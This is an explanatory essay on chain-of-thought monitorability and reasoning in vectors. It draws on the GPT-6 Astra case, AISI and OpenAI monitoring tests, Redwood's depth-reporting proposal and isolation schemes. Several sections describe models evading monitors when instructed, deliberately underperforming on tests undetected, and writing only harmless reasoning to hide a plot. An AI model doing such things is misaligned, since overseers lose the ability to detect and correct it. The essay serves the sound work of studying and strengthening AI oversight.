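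Schulz (2025) proposes using a model's written reasoning as the basis for a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. A developer would first show that the model has no dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and then that monitors can detect any dangerous capability that writing makes possible. A model that can reason at length in vectors might fail the first test, because it could be dangerous without writing anything.

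Overseers could watch what agents do instead of what they write. Agents have to act to cause harm, and tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggest that a monitor could flag many highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning. But subtle misconduct can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly at safety research or on a test of its abilities. An overseer who sees only the model's actions can't tell whether it could have done better.

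### Is text readable enough to protect?

Even text can be hard to follow. When Britain's AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, it found that the model reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors and uses more phrases with no clear meaning. If this continues, labs could keep a promise to use text and still have models whose reasoning nobody can read.

AISI can still generally understand Astra's reasoning, and developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If four answers seem equally likely beforehand and one is certain afterwards, the reasoning has supplied two bits. The method doesn't involve a monitor, so the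 model can't learn to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. However, a high score doesn't guarantee that the reasoning reveals a motive, because "I'll answer B" predicts the output perfectly without giving the reason for it.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that readable reasoning is too fragile to support long-term safety, and that strategies built on it will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this is no reason to break a useful tool early, when no long-term replacement is available. Achiam answered that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique would be dangerous. His warning is a good reason for labs not to rely on readable reasoning alone, but it doesn't show that they would be safer without readable reasoning.

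### When does hidden reasoning become a problem?

Every language model does some reasoning between tokens, so hidden reasoning is a matter of degree. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a researcher, posting as xuan, who compares looping a model's layers to stacking more layers. Xuan would worry much more about a model that ran the equivalent of 100 forward passes before each token.

The premise that vectors take away most of what overseers can read is therefore strong for designs that can reason at length without writing, but weak for designs that add only a loop or two. People who oppose even small steps mostly worry about what will follow. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research points out that a lab using recurrence could increase it massively. Alex Mallen expects that models able to reason privately without limit would learn concepts people don't have. He argues that going back to text would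 by then be very costly for companies.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

This dispute became public on 1 September 2026, when *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. "Neuralese" is researchers' name for reasoning that people can't reliably read. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

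Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". As Hashim notes, Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. But GPT-4, released in 2023, couldn't do much reasoning in one step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write out much of its reasoning on hard problems. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the original report very bad if true, welcomed the reply as great news. Others still thought no company should weaken monitoring even slightly to improve performance.

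Two days after the report, OpenAI released Astra and acknowledged in the system card that its chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. The table compares Astra with its predecessor on measures related to monitoring:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
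| Obeys instructions about how to write its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Maths problems it can solve half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The instructions in the first two rows were harmless, such as using only lower-case letters. A model that controls its reasoning this well might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. The times in the last row are AISI's September estimates, which are somewhat lower than the figures reported in December. AISI warned that Astra's result might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

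Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, largely because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. When Astra reasoned at length, most of the difference disappeared. Monitors given only actions did better with Astra, but those given both reasoning and actions generally did worse.

OpenAI also instructed the models to evade monitoring. Astra was better at this than Sol, though monitors that could see its actions caught far more than those that read only its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming on tests. It found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that the model can do without writing. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this inference, because a model could write down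 only the harmless parts of its reasoning, just as a person plotting a revolution could write train times in a notebook that the secret police read and leave out the plot.

OpenAI justified the release by pointing to Astra's behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. The LessWrong commentary replies that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its chain of thought, which has become less informative.

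### Why did monitorability fall?

OpenAI attributes the fall to Astra's greater intelligence. Tomek Korbak, who studied the problem there and had led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, ruled out changes to the architecture and direct training on the reasoning as causes. Over several generations, models have gained more control over their reasoning and become better at working without it. Pachocki suggests that training may also contribute indirectly, because agents now mix their reasoning with messages and tool calls, many of which developers have to supervise. This makes it harder to separate what is graded in training from what is not.

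The commentary accepts that greater ability explains part of the fall but considers the fall too large for ability to explain all of it. It gives 5 to 9 minutes as the expected result on AISI's maths measure for a model of Astra's general ability. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their reasoning, and the company had found that reinforcement learning reduced that control. Astra's control instead grew during reinforcement learning. The commentary lists recurrent depth, accidental training pressure and training data that discusses how labs monitor reasoning as other possible causes.

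Architecture may matter more than OpenAI's denial suggests. The system card's statement about architecture covers only Astra's control over its reasoning, but extra depth would most directly increase what a model can do without written reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written text, as does better pre-training. It also reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their reasoning. Recurrent depth probably contributed to Astra's result, but public evidence doesn't show how much. OpenAI could find out by comparing otherwise similar models with and without it.

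If OpenAI is right, keeping a text-based design wouldn't have prevented most of the fall, and text will keep becoming less informative as models improve. The commentary calls this the worst case because labs couldn't avoid it by choosing a different architecture. Even then, reasoning in vectors would make the fall larger.

### Could other tools take over?

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted in September that, within a year, monitors that read models' internal states would be at least as good as those that read chains of thought. The experiments with hints give this prediction some support, since probes did about as well with small models that reasoned in vectors as with one that reasoned in words. Greenblatt doubts that strong tools will arrive so soon, and says that if internal monitors do better within a year, it will only be because written reasoning has lost nearly all its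 value.

The evidence so far favours Greenblatt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that current tools don't clearly help the AI agents that audit other models. These tools include activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the chain of thought the best current tool for both safety and interpretability. People outside the field can also understand a chain of thought, while they would have to take a specialist's word for what a probe's score means.

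Better tools for reading a model's internals wouldn't by themselves be a reason to switch to vectors, because a model that reasons in text also has activations, and its overseers can use both. Pachocki wants to combine the two by training monitors that have direct access to a network's internals.

### What does staying readable cost?

The best measurement of the cost comes from a study OpenAI published in December 2025. The company trained models whose pre-training compute varied by a factor of about 100 and gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding. It then tested each model at several levels of reasoning effort.

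A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's capability and was easier to monitor, but it used more computation per answer. If a developer used that extra computation to let the larger model reason for longer, the larger model would be slightly more capable than the smaller one but much harder to monitor. OpenAI calls the capability a developer gives up by choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax".

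The tax may be different in practice. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. They tested the models on tasks similar to the training tasks and didn't account for the longer wait for an answer.

The study compares larger and smaller models that all reason in text, so it doesn't show what a lab gives up by avoiding vectors. The best published evidence is the full-bandwidth transformer's gain of a few points, and that model had only a billion parameters. Leading labs may know of larger gains. Hashim explains that recurrent depth is commercially attractive because it lets a smaller, cheaper model perform better.

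Labs can also get more information from text with little extra work. In the same study, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave monitors the reasoning behind the new answers. This improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. The reasoning helped more than the answers alone, which suggests that a model's reasoning reveals more than its answers to the user. Developers can save this check for cases that need a closer look.

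As long as the known gains from vectors stay this small, giving them up seems worthwhile for agents that can do serious harm. If the gains were much larger, the decision would be harder, and labs would be less likely to keep a voluntary promise to avoid vectors.

### What could labs do?

The strictest option is for labs to commit to passing only text between reasoning steps. Korbak has said it would be one of the darkest days of the current AI era if a leading lab trained a frontier-scale model that is recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable, and wants labs to jointly commit to preventing this. The natural-language-rooted test could define such a commitment, but it would also rule out designs whose vectors turn out to be readable, as DiffusionGemma's largely seem to be.

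Labs could instead allow limited recurrence, keeping some of the gain while still requiring models to write out long reasoning. Nanda isn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but fears that labs would gradually move to many loops. A limit on opaque serial depth would set a definite stopping point if outsiders could check it.

On 10 September 2026 Redwood Research published a proposal asking companies to report the depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Outside evaluators could verify the figures without seeing a model's design, because they could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false claims. Companies could also report whether a new method improves what a model can do without written reasoning by more than the model's overall progress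 would predict.

Redwood also wants companies to test monitorability regularly and let outside experts see the full results and run their own experiments. The tests would include prompting or training a model to evade monitors, because a model without that training might hide its ability to evade them. In another test, researchers would build a model with a known fault and see whether auditors could find and explain it. Each company would also publish a policy explaining how it trades performance against monitorability and what evidence would persuade it that a deeper design is safe.

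Because the proposal doesn't limit depth, people who disagree about recurrence can still agree to measure depth. Achiam warns that publishing technical methods helps other developers catch up, so the bar for disclosure should be high. A depth figure reveals much less than a description of the design, which is one reason Redwood prefers it.

A lab could also let agents use continuous states freely and rely on white-box tools, which examine a network's internals. The lab would first need to show that these tools still work when a model reasons for a long time, meets unfamiliar situations or has something to hide. The studies of small models don't show this. The lab could check with Redwood's auditing tests, by comparing auditors who can read a model's reasoning with auditors who have only the tools.

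Isolating a model doesn't require reading its internal states, so it works the same way whether the model reasons in words or vectors. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose isolating powerful models with a special hypervisor, software that runs programs inside simulated computers and controls which parts of the real machine they can use. Such barriers have to be very strong. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, warns that an ordinary simulated computer isn't enough to contain an agent with modern hacking skills, and *Guillotine* also argues that new isolation mechanisms are needed.

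Isolation works best alongside monitoring, because even perfect isolation would solve only part of the problem. An agent that answers email or edits a company's code needs access to the outside world, and every permission weakens its isolation. People may also act on what an isolated agent gives them, such as a flawed piece of safety research.

### Competition, commitments and law

Everyone benefits from monitorable AI, but a lab that gives up a useful technique to protect it may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that if deeper models work better, labs are unlikely to keep depth low for long. A lab that hears OpenAI has abandoned readable reasoning may feel free to do the same, even if the rumour is false.

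Labs have some reasons of their own to hold back. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers, because the same alignment flaw is more dangerous in a more capable model. Customers may also avoid agents that nobody can check. But a lab gets the benefits of a deeper model immediately, while the harm from losing oversight may come later and fall on other people.

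The labs' commitments are still weak. In 2025, Korbak, Pachocki and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, but the recommendation doesn't bind their employers. In the Astra system card, OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. The company didn't explain how it would define that limit, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell when it has been crossed.

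Pachocki thinks voluntary measures won't be enough and calls for widely mandated safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Labs have shown that they will accept some delay. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. But it also warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so auditors may have few precise measures to check. Opaque serial depth is one of the few relevant quantities already defined.

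Europe has a channel for some of this information. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the monitorability reports that researchers asked for in 2025 into a filing to the EU's AI Office. In the United States, the policy analyst Dean Ball wants legislation to establish independent technical assessments of leading labs. He compares the argument over Astra to people debating a company's finances on social media because the company has no audited accounts. O'Keefe and Winter argue more generally that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

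Reporting and audits would still allow continuous states, but a law could ban particular designs. According to the LessWrong commentary, a ban is justified if a technique would otherwise start a race to the bottom. Such a ban would be hard to write. A ban on recurrence might cover harmless designs while allowing a very deep model without loops, and a ban on vectors would cover every neural network. A limit on depth would be more precise, but lawmakers would have to revise it as ordinary models grew deeper. Mandatory reporting is the better first step because it would help lawmakers decide where to set a limit.

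### Narrow controllers

Learned codes and finite abstractions are more practical than text for a program that balances a robot or runs a pump. Such a controller doesn't need sentences, and the rules it must follow may involve only a few measurable quantities. These methods seem to reduce its ability only slightly, and the resulting machine can be small enough to check.

Even here, engineers don't always need a discrete state, since they can verify some small continuous controllers directly or rely on a shield. A discrete state is most useful when the controller has to remember earlier events, designers can describe its surroundings well, or operators want a compact record of normal operation.

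Many robots will need both discrete and continuous internal states. In a kitchen robot, for example, a language model might write "put the pan on the stove" and pass the instruction to a controller that moves the arm. Overseers could read the plan, and engineers could test or verify the controller separately. Vectors inside the controller would be much less worrying than vectors in the planner, as long as the controller handled only movement and the two parts communicated through a short list of readable commands. If the planner also sent the controller a long vector, overseers could no longer be sure that the written instruction was the whole message.
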